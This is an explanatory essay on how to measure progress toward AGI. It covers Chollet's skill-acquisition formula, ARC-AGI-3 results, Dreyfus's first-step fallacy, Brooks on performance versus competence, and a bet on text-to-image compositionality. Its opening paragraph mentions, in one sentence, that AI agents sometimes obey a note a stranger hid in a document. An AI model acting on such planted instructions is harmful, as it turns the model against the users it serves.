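Both lists start from human abilities, which may be the wrong place to start for a machine. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory comes from differences between people's test scores, so it misses any ability that every adult has to the same degree, and a machine might lack such an ability. For example, few adults would take orders from a note a stranger hid in a document, but AI agents sometimes do. The lists can also include things a machine hardly needs. Drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds is worth 1% of the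 Hendrycks score, a third as much as having a voice. Burnell and colleagues accept that some human abilities may not matter for AI and call their list a starting point.

### How much did it learn, and from how little?

François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, doesn't rely on a list of abilities. A simplified formula for skill-acquisition efficiency, the measure Chollet proposed in 2019, is:

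$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Skill is how well the system ends up doing a task. Priors are the knowledge built into it before it starts the task, and experience is the practice or data it gets on the task. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond anything the system has already seen. A system that masters an unfamiliar task after a little practice scores higher than one that masters it after seeing millions of examples.

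VALL-E's priors include its 60,000 hours of training audio, so its three-second clone looks less efficient when we count priors as well as experience. A person who heard four hours of speech a day would need about 41 years to hear that much audio. That is more than a young adult has heard, but not vastly more, and people also inherit brains that evolution has adapted to speech. So the training data alone doesn't rule out calling VALL-E an efficient learner.

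The other terms are less favourable. Generalisation difficulty is low because a new speaker usually falls within the range of voices the model learned in training. The average also covers only one kind of task, while a measure of general intelligence has to cover many.

Much of the improvement since 2023 wouldn't count as progress on this measure. ZONOS3-Mini makes better clones, but it was trained on far more data. Its 6.1 million hours of training audio would take about 4,200 years to hear at four hours a day. VALL-E 2 is a better example of progress in Chollet's sense, since it did nearly as well on audiobooks with a fifth of its usual training data.

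Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are designed to limit how much prior knowledge helps. Their puzzles need only basic notions people have from early childhood, such as objects and counting. The latest version, which the ARC Prize Foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), is a set of simple games with no instructions. As Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the player sees a grid of coloured squares and a list of permitted moves, and has to work out what the objects are, what the moves do and how to win. The score compares the player's number of moves with that of people playing for the first time. A system gets 100% if it finishes every level in no more moves than the human baseline.

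People can solve all the games. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.51%. By July it was 7.78%, and in early September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that the model used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. These are the latest scores, from ARC Prize's results table and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

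| Model | Standard setup | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The gap between the columns comes largely from memory. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it keeps. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the alternative preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a large gain from the same two changes with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Software around the model can evidently supply some of the memory it lacks, at least for the length of a game.

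The games also require a system to discover what its task is, which three-second voice cloning does not. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition, running on a single graphics card. It doesn't update its weights on the test games. Like VALL-E, it adapts to a new case through its input, but it also uses files that it writes for itself. To work out the task, it guesses at a rule, tries a few moves, and records which guesses held up and which failed. VALL-E always has the same task, and only the voice and the words change.

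Even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 leaves out part of Chollet's formula, because it counts moves within a game but doesn't count how much the model learned beforehand. The same omission makes "three seconds" a misleading description of voice cloning. The problem is less serious for ARC-AGI-3 because its games are unfamiliar and avoid language and outside knowledge, but a developer could still train a model on similar games and the score wouldn't show it.

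ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The best models now meet the efficiency requirement in these games, but "any skill" covers far more than these games. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and another co-author of the Hendrycks definition, made a similar objection in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He called the result impressive but no proof of AGI, and predicted trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. The foundation is working on ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal says will test whether systems can produce new ideas.

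Scores on the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, also rose quickly. The winning entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and the 2026 winner scored 91.25%. These gains are much stronger evidence than a voice clone that AI has become more general, because the tests are designed to give systems unfamiliar problems. The speed of the gains also suggests that each version covers less of general intelligence than it seemed to when every model was failing it.

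### Measuring generality, or dropping the goal

Some researchers would stop trying to measure intelligence at all. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that nobody agrees on what intelligence is and that tests of it are poor guides to usefulness. They compared models' ARC-AGI scores with their ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and found that a higher score on one often didn't mean a higher rating on the other. They propose measuring generality, which they define as expected performance across a range of tasks:

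$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[f_M(t)]$$

Here *f* is how well model *M* does on task *t*, from 0 to 1, and *Q* gives the probability of each task. If *Q* contains a thousand equally likely tasks and reading aloud in a given voice is one of them, VALL-E scores at most 0.1%. If *Q* reflects the work of an audiobook studio, VALL-E scores much higher. Somebody still has to choose *Q*, just as Hendrycks and colleagues had to choose their weights. The advantage is that the choice is explicit and can change with people's needs.

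Dhar and colleagues recognise that two systems can have the same average when one fails easy tasks and the other fails only hard ones. They therefore add a measure of how widely a system's successes are spread over levels of difficulty, and treat a smaller spread as a sign of greater generality:

$$S^2 = \int_0^\infty (h-\bar{h})^2\,\psi(h)\,dh, \qquad \text{generality} = \frac{1}{S}$$

In this formula, *h* is difficulty, ψ(*h*) is the average success rate at that difficulty, and *h̄* is the average difficulty of the tasks the system succeeds at. The formula gives an absurd result for a narrow system. Suppose one system can do every task up to some level of difficulty, and a voice cloner can do one task in a thousand at each of those levels. The cloner's *S*² is a thousand times smaller, so it comes out about 32 times more general. Adjusting for the total number of successes would only make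 the two systems tie. The spread is informative only alongside the average success rate, which does differ between them.

In 2025 Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues went further and argued that AI researchers should stop treating AGI as the field's guiding goal. They object that the term makes researchers seem to share an aim when they don't, and they want more specific goals. On that view, it makes more sense to ask whether cloning can give someone with motor neurone disease their own voice back, and how much fraud it makes possible, than to work out what percentage of an AGI a voice is. Those questions are better for deciding whether to build a voice cloner, but they are less help in estimating how soon AI could do most human work. That still requires some way to measure how broad AI's abilities are.

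## Can a narrow success be a first step toward general intelligence?

Voice is worth only three points out of 100 on the Hendrycks definition of AGI, but a small success can still be the start of a large one. Philosophers and AI researchers have argued since the 1960s about whether building a machine that does one thing well is progress toward one that can do everything. Most of their arguments predate zero-shot voice cloning, and some predate any system that could do more than one kind of task, so an argument that works against VALL-E may fail against the general-purpose models of late 2026.

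### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

The best-known objection came from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he reviewed programs that played games, solved problems, translated text and recognised patterns, and found that each field had seen "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties". Chess was typical. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years. In 1960 a chess program that Simon had helped to write lost to a ten-year-old novice.

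Dreyfus thought researchers stayed optimistic because they pictured intelligence as a continuum, with their programs at the low end and people further up. A leading anthology of the time defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus pointed out that by this definition "the first man to climb a tree could claim tangible progress" toward the moon. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) uses Dreyfus's later name for this mistake, the first-step fallacy, and credits the term to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. She also quotes Dreyfus's description of a field in which "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress".

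The argument has two premises. The first is that an early success counts as progress only if more of the same would eventually reach the goal. The second is that nobody had shown that more of the same would get AI there, and the repeated stalls suggested it would not.

Dreyfus also predicted where progress would stop. He thought digital computers could handle word lists and games with simple, exact rules, but that everyday activities such as using a natural language were "totally intractable" for them because people rely on context they never spell out. That prediction failed, since today's models use language fluently and run on digital computers. Papert (1968) had already complained, in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, that Dreyfus treated a failure to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none could exist.

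Dreyfus was closer to the truth about methods. Programs that followed handwritten rules never got far with ordinary language, and in that sense the field did have to start again. It succeeded with networks that learn from examples. These are more like the machine suggested by the mathematician Claude Shannon, whom Dreyfus quoted with approval, which works with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities".

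*The Mountaineer's Fallacy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a good reply to the first premise. It retells the story with Mount Everest in place of the tree, then points out that when nobody can make headway on the real problem, work on neighbouring problems may reveal its key parts. A low climb can also count as progress. Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket, launched in 1926, rose about 12 metres, which is lower than many trees, but it was a step toward the moon because engineers could build bigger rockets on the same principle.

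VALL-E could get better at cloning voices forever without becoming a machine that can plan a journey. Its method, predicting tokens, is more like a step toward general intelligence. VALL-E put that method to a new use, but it wasn't the first step, because GPT-3 had already shown in 2020 how far token prediction could go with text.

Mitchell's own examples show how hard it can be to tell at the time whether a narrow success is a first step toward general intelligence. Mitchell lists three systems that people had hailed as first steps: the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and GPT-3. The first two led to little that resembles general intelligence. GPT-3 led to ChatGPT and the models that followed, so the people who called it a "step toward general intelligence" now look right. One clue in 2020 was that GPT-3 could translate, do simple arithmetic and answer questions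 without separate training for each. VALL-E's ability to copy emotion and room echo was a much smaller clue of that kind.

The second premise is now much weaker against general-purpose models, because their abilities have kept widening instead of stalling after an early success. It is still logically possible that an obstacle lies ahead, and in 2021 Mitchell suggested common sense. But if progress can be discontinuous, present failures are also a poor guide to how much work is left. In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) doubts that anyone can measure the remaining distance, and says that general intelligence may take only a small further step once the missing insights arrive.

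### What a person who could do this could also do

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, has an explanation for why narrow successes impress people so much. If a stranger in a foreign city gives you clear directions, you would reasonably guess that they can also tell you how to pay on the bus. Brooks (2017) calls the directions a performance and the wider ability behind them a competence. People are good at judging competence from performance in other people, but not in machines.

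People go wrong when they infer a machine's general competence from its performance on one task. Someone who tells you that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park can also say what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far it flies and whether a three-month-old could play. The image-labelling software of 2017 could produce the caption but couldn't answer any of those questions. "Human style generalizations just do not apply", Brooks wrote. *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015) had made the same point about chess programs, which beat every human player but can't explain why a move is good. Brooks argued that making them stronger "gets us no closer to competence in chess".

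People are even more likely to mistake a narrow success for broader ability in speech than in chess, because a person who reads a sentence aloud with natural stress has usually understood it. An impressionist who could imitate a stranger after hearing three seconds of speech would also know whether the sentence was a joke, and could make up the next one. VALL-E can do neither, so Brooks's argument fully applies to it.

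Mitchell describes the related error of assuming that what is hard for people is hard for machines. Conversation is easy for people but took machines decades, whereas imitating a stranger's voice is hard for people and easier for machines. GPT-Live-1's smooth turn-taking may therefore be the more significant achievement, even though voice cloning impresses people more.

Brooks's examples no longer hold for general-purpose models. A current model can answer all the Frisbee questions from the photo. In 2017 Brooks also wrote that no program understood a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. His caution about inference still applies. Because models' abilities are more uneven than people's, one performance is weaker evidence of a model's general ability than it would be of a person's.

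The caution matters most for robots. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) calls videos of dancing and somersaulting robots "humanoid robot theater". Their makers used trial-and-error training to perfect each routine for one particular floor, and the same robot couldn't walk around an unfamiliar building with a towel on the ground. Some months later, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks still knew of no laboratory demonstration of a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its clutter and steps.

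### Right answers from an unknown method

In the 1981 philosophy article *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block argues that a machine that could answer everything a person can might still lack intelligence. Block defends the view that whether behaviour is intelligent "depends on the character of the internal information processing that produces it".

To show this, Block imagines a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. Whatever the human types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and replies with its next line. It would talk as well as a person, but all the intelligence would belong to the people who wrote the conversations.

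Nobody could build such a machine. If only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, the list for a hundred-word conversation would have 10 to the power of 100 entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This doesn't refute Block's argument, which requires only that the machine be conceivable. But any real machine with such wide conversational ability must do something cleverer than look up whole conversations. *Behaviorism and psychologism* gives another reply, accepting that the machine isn't intelligent but attributing this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner workings.

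Roitblat uses Block's argument to criticize AI tests. A system with general intelligence would pass the test, but inferring general intelligence from a pass is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, because other methods could also produce a pass. Similarly, Roitblat says, finding the cookie jar empty doesn't show who took the cookies.

One of Roitblat's examples is a test built from sentences such as "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence". The system has to decide who "they" are. A model could get the answer right without the common sense this seems to need, because its training texts link fear more closely with councilmen. Ten models have scored above 85% on the test using different methods, and the scores don't show which method any of them used.

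This is logically correct, but people rarely learn about the world by deduction alone. An empty jar is good evidence against the only person who was in the house. The strength of such evidence depends on how plausible the other explanations are.

We know how VALL-E works because Wang and colleagues published the method. The system continues a recording, which doesn't require it to understand the sentence. A close likeness to the speaker's voice isn't a good reason to infer understanding, since a tape recorder reproduces a voice even more closely without understanding anything.

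Roitblat also argues that people do most of the work in current AI and the machine gets the credit. The paper lists 17 human contributions to a generative model, from the training data to the prompt, and one machine contribution, adjusting the weights. Roitblat calls the machine's dependence on people "anthropogenic debt" and compares the machine to a runner who drives most of a marathon and walks the last few feet. The argument fits VALL-E well, because Wang and colleagues chose the audiobooks, the codec, the phonemes and how to divide the task between two models.

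The argument is less successful against the general-purpose models, because Roitblat based part of it on a prediction about problems that need an insight rather than a procedure. One example is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two opposite corners are cut off. Trying arrangements could take a very long time. The insight is that every domino covers one square of each colour, while the two missing corners were the same colour, so it can't work. Roitblat wrote that current models could repeat known solutions of this kind but couldn't solve "insight problems for which there is no known answer". The models' new mathematical proofs count against that, because there were no existing proofs to repeat.

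How much the method matters also depends on what one wants to know. Dhar and colleagues distinguish realism, the idea that researchers should model intelligence itself, from generality, the aim of performing well on a broad range of tasks. Block's argument is about realism. An employer who wants to know whether a model can do a job has less reason to care about the method, though it still affects how the model performs when the job changes.

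### Skills that stay frozen

In *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), an essay first titled "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence", Yarrow Bouchard writes, "General intelligence means learning fast." Bouchard thinks a collection of skills is not enough, however large it gets.

Bouchard's main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. It first studied a large set of human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Even a human professional who practised 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have played for only about 23 years, so the human still learns more than 2,500 times faster. Bouchard expects AlphaStar to do well against a human in a best-of-five match but lose a best-of-100 spread over a month, because the human would work out its habits while AlphaStar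 stayed the same.

The comparison leaves out what evolution gave the human player, but the point about change doesn't depend on the exact ratio. Having a skill, in the everyday sense, means still being able to use it when circumstances change.

Bouchard's objection holds for VALL-E, even though the model adapts to a new voice from three seconds of audio, because that adaptation is shallow. Even a new language would require more training. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) treats this as typical of narrow AI, which people usually have to reprogram when the context changes a little.

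This argument applies only partly to general-purpose models. Their weights are also normally fixed by the time people use them, but they can now learn far more in context than how to imitate a voice, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores show. Bouchard also asked why language models had never produced a correct new idea in any scientific or academic field, but they have since produced the new proofs. Still, a human StarCraft player would improve over the month, and models remain weak at storing what they learn.

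Bouchard put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under one in a thousand, partly on physical grounds. Bouchard's essay cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that scaling up one kind of training by as much again as it already has been would take five times the electricity the world now generates in a year. This is a strong reason to doubt that more of the same training will produce AGI. But to justify such a confident forecast, Bouchard would also have to rule out better training, which the calculation doesn't do.

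### Achievements that stop counting

People who defend narrow achievements complain that once a machine can do something, critics decide it never needed intelligence. They call this the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler expressed the same idea by defining intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet.

Chess is the standard example. According to Roitblat, Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1979 that winning at chess would take general intelligence. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching through huge numbers of moves. Sutton (2019) writes in *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers who had tried to build human knowledge of chess into their programs "were not good losers" and dismissed the winning method as brute force.

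It was reasonable to stop using chess as a test of general intelligence, even though some people resented it. Deep Blue showed that Hofstadter had guessed wrong about what chess requires. Changing the test becomes a problem when critics do it after every success, since no evidence could then change their minds. The best protection is to name the test beforehand. Brooks has done this since 2018 with a list of dated predictions, scored publicly each year. He had hoped that journalists and researchers would stop treating the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, as a valid measure of progress. He now thinks they have, because the performance of ChatGPT and similar systems "pushes way past the old comparisons".

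Companies also redefine goals, usually to make them easier to reach. Brooks points out that a "self-driving car" once meant a private car that needed no human driver, on board or remote. It now usually means a taxi whose operator has people ready to give it instructions remotely. A "flying car" used to mean something you could also drive on a road, but the current prototypes are electric helicopters without wheels. Anyone assessing a claim that AGI has arrived, or is one step closer, also needs to check whether the meaning of "AGI" has changed.

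The AI effect is a weak argument for counting voice cloning as progress toward general intelligence. Vocal mimicry, which parrots do well, was never a standard test of intelligence, so critics didn't have to change their standards to discount it. The argument is stronger for general-purpose models. Critics can dismiss chess, translation and exam questions one at a time, with some justification each time, but it is harder to dismiss a single system that does so many of the things people once proposed as tests.

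### General methods and narrow machines

Sutton's essay also contains the best case for seeing VALL-E as a step toward AGI. Looking back over 70 years of research, Sutton concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Methods that build in researchers' own knowledge of chess or speech do better for a while, but computing power keeps getting cheaper, and simpler methods that use more of it then outperform them. Sutton calls this the bitter lesson because it is hard on the people whose expertise turns out not to matter.

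VALL-E fits the pattern fairly well. It dropped the speaker encoder, a specialised part, and trained on far more data, although later systems brought speaker encoders back. If one general method keeps outperforming specialised ones on unrelated tasks, that is some reason to think it could do so on most tasks.

Sutton's lesson is about methods, however, and Deep Blue, like GSLM, was a narrow machine built with a general method. It relied on search backed by computing power, which is about as general as methods get, but it could only play chess. So Sutton can be right that its victory was a triumph for general methods, and Brooks can also be right that it was no progress toward competence.

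The lesson also leaves open where general methods stop working. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, agrees that they keep winning but asks "within what problem-space bounding frontier?" Brooks suggests one boundary. A robot that helps an old person out of bed has to sense and control force safely, which he expects to require new designs and materials that machine learning can't supply. Sutton has become more doubtful too. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus forecasts that AGI will not arrive in 2026 or 2027 and names Sutton among the prominent researchers who had recently voiced concerns.

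Even so, the record since 2019 mostly supports the essay. Sutton wrote it before GPT-3, and the broadest AI systems now come from large-scale training on varied data. Brooks gives an older example. Backpropagation, the procedure for working out how to adjust a network's weights, took thirty years to become the basis of deep learning, and many researchers were sure along the way that it had no future. "They were wrong", Brooks writes, but he adds that it wouldn't have been surprising if they had been right.

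### Is broad competence enough?

Some people think the question of first steps is settled because AGI is already here. In 2023, the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in the magazine Noema that the leading language models were already general because they could discuss almost any topic, perform many kinds of task, work in many languages and follow instructions for jobs their makers hadn't planned. They acknowledged that the models had serious flaws, but noted that ENIAC, the 1945 machine, did too, and historians still count it as a general-purpose computer.

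The case for calling a model a first step toward general intelligence was debatable for the models of 2023 and is far stronger for those of late 2026. It rests entirely on the breadth of a model's abilities, so it doesn't support the same claim about a speech-only system.

Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* takes a middle position. Todd was responding in 2026 to people who said that Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 were already AGI. Todd called such models "impressively general, but not yet AGI", because they were superhuman at some cognitive tasks but worse than almost everyone at others, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, running a vending machine while someone tries to cheat it, and learning from more than about a week of experience. Todd also thought the models were weaker than human experts at original research, but that judgment quickly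 became outdated.

A common answer is that the raw intelligence is there and only needs the right software around it. Todd replies that building that software is a large part of the challenge, and that nobody has AGI until someone has built it. But once the software exists, it should count as part of the system, as Burnell and colleagues say.

Todd and the people who say AGI is already here disagree more about where to draw the line than about what the models can do. Todd admits that any line is arbitrary, but defends drawing it at the human level because AI that reached it would have much larger effects on the economy and on science. An AI with narrower abilities than a person remains a tool that makes people more productive, while one that could do almost everything a person can would be more like an addition to the workforce. Todd worries that announcing AGI too early would lead people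 to conclude that it wasn't such a big deal.

Todd treats generality as a matter of degree, and so accepts something close to the continuum that Dreyfus and Mitchell reject. Even on that view, a voice cloner represents little progress toward general intelligence, because producing a more convincing clone is still the same task.

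## Does text-to-image generation show more than voice cloning does?

Hendrycks and colleagues give voice and image generation the same weight, 3% of AGI each, but a generated image can be better evidence of general ability. VALL-E can read a sentence aloud without using its meaning. An image generator that did the same would often produce a picture that visibly doesn't match the sentence.

People at AI companies made large claims for image generation early on. When OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022, Prafulla Dhariwal, one of its researchers, called models that connect vision and language a crucial step toward "eventually developing AGI". Marcus quoted the remark in *Horse rides astronaut* and argued that DALL-E 2 and its rivals barely understood the sentences people typed. Much of the later debate over what AI-generated images prove has been about that objection.

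### How a sentence becomes a picture

A text encoder, often taken from a language model, converts the prompt into lists of numbers that represent its words in context. The system then uses those numbers to generate an image in one of two main ways.

The more common way is diffusion, which removes noise step by step. During training, software takes a captioned picture and mixes it with random noise:

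$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon$$

Here *x*₀ is the original picture, ε is the noise, and *a*ₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise increases. The network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the encoded caption, and learns to estimate the noise. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, often over a few dozen steps. The broad layout appears before the details.

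Left alone, the caption often has too little influence. Developers therefore have the network make two estimates at each step, one with the caption and one with a blank in its place, and exaggerate the difference:

$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \varepsilon_{\text{blank}} + w\,(\varepsilon_{\text{caption}} - \varepsilon_{\text{blank}})$$

The number *w* is called the guidance. Raising it ties the picture more closely to the caption, up to a point.

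The other way is to predict tokens, as VALL-E does. The first DALL-E, which OpenAI announced in January 2021, treated a small picture as a grid of 32 by 32 tokens, each chosen from a list of 8,192. It predicted all 1,024 tokens in order, as a continuation of the caption, and a decoder turned them into an image.

The encoder can matter as much as the choice between these two methods. DALL-E 2 relied on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. A model can usually find the caption for a photo of an astronaut on a horse just by detecting an astronaut and a horse, because hardly any other caption mentions both. CLIP could therefore do well in training without representing who was riding whom. Google's Imagen, announced a month after DALL-E 2, took its encoder from a language model trained only on text.

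In 2025 OpenAI began using GPT-4o, a language model, to generate images directly in ChatGPT. Until then ChatGPT had written a prompt and sent it to DALL-E 3, a separate image model. With GPT-4o, the same model processed the conversation and generated the image, so anything it had learned from text could in principle affect the image. OpenAI has published few details of the design, so it is hard to say how much of the later improvement came from this change.

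### What a prompt can demand

An image generator has to meet at least five requirements when someone asks for three red kettles to the left of a blue teapot in a shop window on Christmas Eve, with a sign showing the date.

- It has to bind each colour to the right object. "Blue kettles and a red teapot" uses almost the same words for a different picture.
- It has to draw exactly three kettles, although nothing in diffusion counts objects as they form.
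- It has to put the kettles on the correct side of the teapot.
- It has to write legibly on the sign.
- It has to know that Christmas Eve is 24 December, which the request doesn't mention.

A system could also satisfy some of these demands by luck. If it drew the right objects but assigned colours and sides at random, it would get both right in a quarter of its pictures. In ten attempts, it would have a 94% chance of getting both right at least once. One good image picked from a batch is therefore weak evidence that the system understood the request.

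### The bet on five pictures

Compositionality is the way the meaning of a whole depends on its parts and how they fit together, so "horse rides astronaut" means something different from "astronaut rides horse". Marcus (2022), in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?*, called it "the touchstone for AI" and dated the complaint that neural networks lack it to 35 years earlier.

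The evidence in 2022 supported Marcus. Imagen could draw an astronaut riding a horse, but it failed in all four published attempts to draw a horse riding an astronaut. Behnam Neyshabur, a scientist at Google, then got the picture by wording the request differently. Marcus pointed out that Imagen could evidently draw the scene, which ruled out excuses such as a lack of training pictures. The failure had to lie in how Imagen connected the words to the image. *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (Marcus, Davis and Aaronson, 2022) had tested OpenAI's system on 14 deliberately hard prompts. For five of them, at least one of ten images was completely right.

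Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, expected better language models to fix most of these mistakes within months. A reader called Vitor replied that the problem looked "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building general intelligence itself. In June 2022 they bet $100 on it.

Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* gives Alexander's reasons. In early 2020 Marcus had published simple questions that GPT-2 got wrong. Alexander gave nine of them to a version of GPT-3, which answered five to seven correctly, depending on how strict the marking was. He also tried similar questions he wrote himself, in case OpenAI had trained the model on the published ones. He concluded that failures of this kind tend to disappear in the next model or two. He conceded that this didn't prove Marcus wrong about intelligence, since someone could fix every published flaw in a crude 1960s chatbot and still not have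 an intelligent machine.

The terms covered five pictures:

- a woman in a library, in stained glass, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
- a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat, as an oil painting
- a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail, as digital art
- an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick, as a 3D render
- a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball, as pixel art

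The best available model would make ten images for each of the five prompts on 1 June 2025. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one image was correct in every detail. The essayist Gwern would settle any dispute.

Three months later, Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* announced that Imagen had passed three prompts. Imagen could not be used to draw people, so Alexander had replaced them with robots. Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings of AI output, asked ten of its workers to judge the images. Only the image of the cat clearly passed. The raters were split on whether a globe on the llama's rear was a bell, and none of them thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer.

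Marcus also objected that five prompts were very few, that one success in ten tries was a generous pass mark, and that Alexander had run several models and based his claim on the best one. He preferred Winoground, a 1,600-item test in which a model has to match pairs of pictures with captions that use the same words in different orders. People scored about 90%, and the models its makers tested did little better than chance. Alexander withdrew the claim. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* describes what happened next.

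| Date | Model | Judge | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | 2 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander and Gwern | 5 of 5 |

GPT-4o got each picture right on its first attempt, which answers the complaint about ten tries. Vitor conceded, but objected that Alexander had changed the terms slightly and twice declared victory without consulting him. Alexander accepted the criticism and apologised in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*.

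### What the result showed

Alexander took the result as support for the view that "real understanding" is what we call pattern-matching once the patterns are as deep as the ones people can match. He admitted that GPT-4o still failed a harder prompt, which asked for a fox in lipstick reading a newspaper, with a ball under its arm and a raven on its shoulder. He compared the failure to a person trying to hold too much in working memory.

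Marcus, in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, agreed that Alexander had won the bet but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. The five prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them or on pictures like them. Marcus asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. GPT-4o failed four times in a row. On the first attempt, the person had two arms, the bear two heads and the bicycle one wheel. Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

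Training on the published prompts probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. Alexander replied that GPT-4o also succeeded on new prompts of similar difficulty. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten tried altered versions of Marcus's own 2022 examples and got a correct stack of coloured blocks and a horse riding a cowboy. But Marcus reported in *Image generation* in June 2025 that Google's Imagen 4 still failed to put a horse on an astronaut in four attempts. By April 2026, Willison (2026) had shared a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle.

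Neither side's theory was entirely right. In 2022 Marcus called it wishful thinking to expect systems that never explicitly work out a sentence's structure to be fully sensitive to it. GPT-4o probably doesn't work it out explicitly either, yet it handles the cases he used. Alexander guessed that a bigger but "otherwise basically no different" DALL-E 3 would solve everything within a year or two. DALL-E 3 passed two prompts when it came out. Solving them all took three years and required a language model that could generate images.

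The result counts most against Vitor's claim. If drawing those five scenes had been as hard as general intelligence, GPT-4o would have been an AGI, which neither Alexander nor Marcus believed. It is more natural to conclude that the task was easier than it looked, as chess had been. The result is therefore good evidence that AI was improving faster than Vitor expected, but also a reason to give correct pictures of this kind less weight as signs of progress toward general intelligence.

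### Pictures that need working out

Simple prompts no longer separate the best systems. GenEval, a widely used test from 2023, has 553 prompts covering tasks such as counting, colours and positions, according to *From "What" to "How"* (2026). Scores on it have risen from 0.61 out of 1 to about 0.90. Generating legible text is mostly solved too. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) reports that the best system in its comparison scores 98.8 out of 100 on a test of generating long passages of text in images.

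Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) collected 801 harder prompts in *GenOlympiad*. One is for an image of 23 dice that add up to 131. The system has to work out a combination that fits, such as sixteen sixes and seven fives, before it can draw one. Another is for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun.

To grade the dice, software first uses a vision model to answer easy questions, such as whether the picture contains dice at all. The software then draws a box around each die and reads the number, and a short program counts the boxes and adds up the numbers. The strict score is the percentage of pictures that meet every condition. If the software can't mark the objects reliably, the researchers leave that picture out, so each model's score covers a slightly different set of prompts.

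Google's Nano Banana Pro had the highest strict score of any image model, 23.9%. Hu and colleagues chose the prompts for their difficulty, so the score is a poor guide to everyday requests. Comparing ways of drawing is more useful. They also had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the prompts for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5, and had GPT-6 Astra draw by writing a program instead of using an image model.

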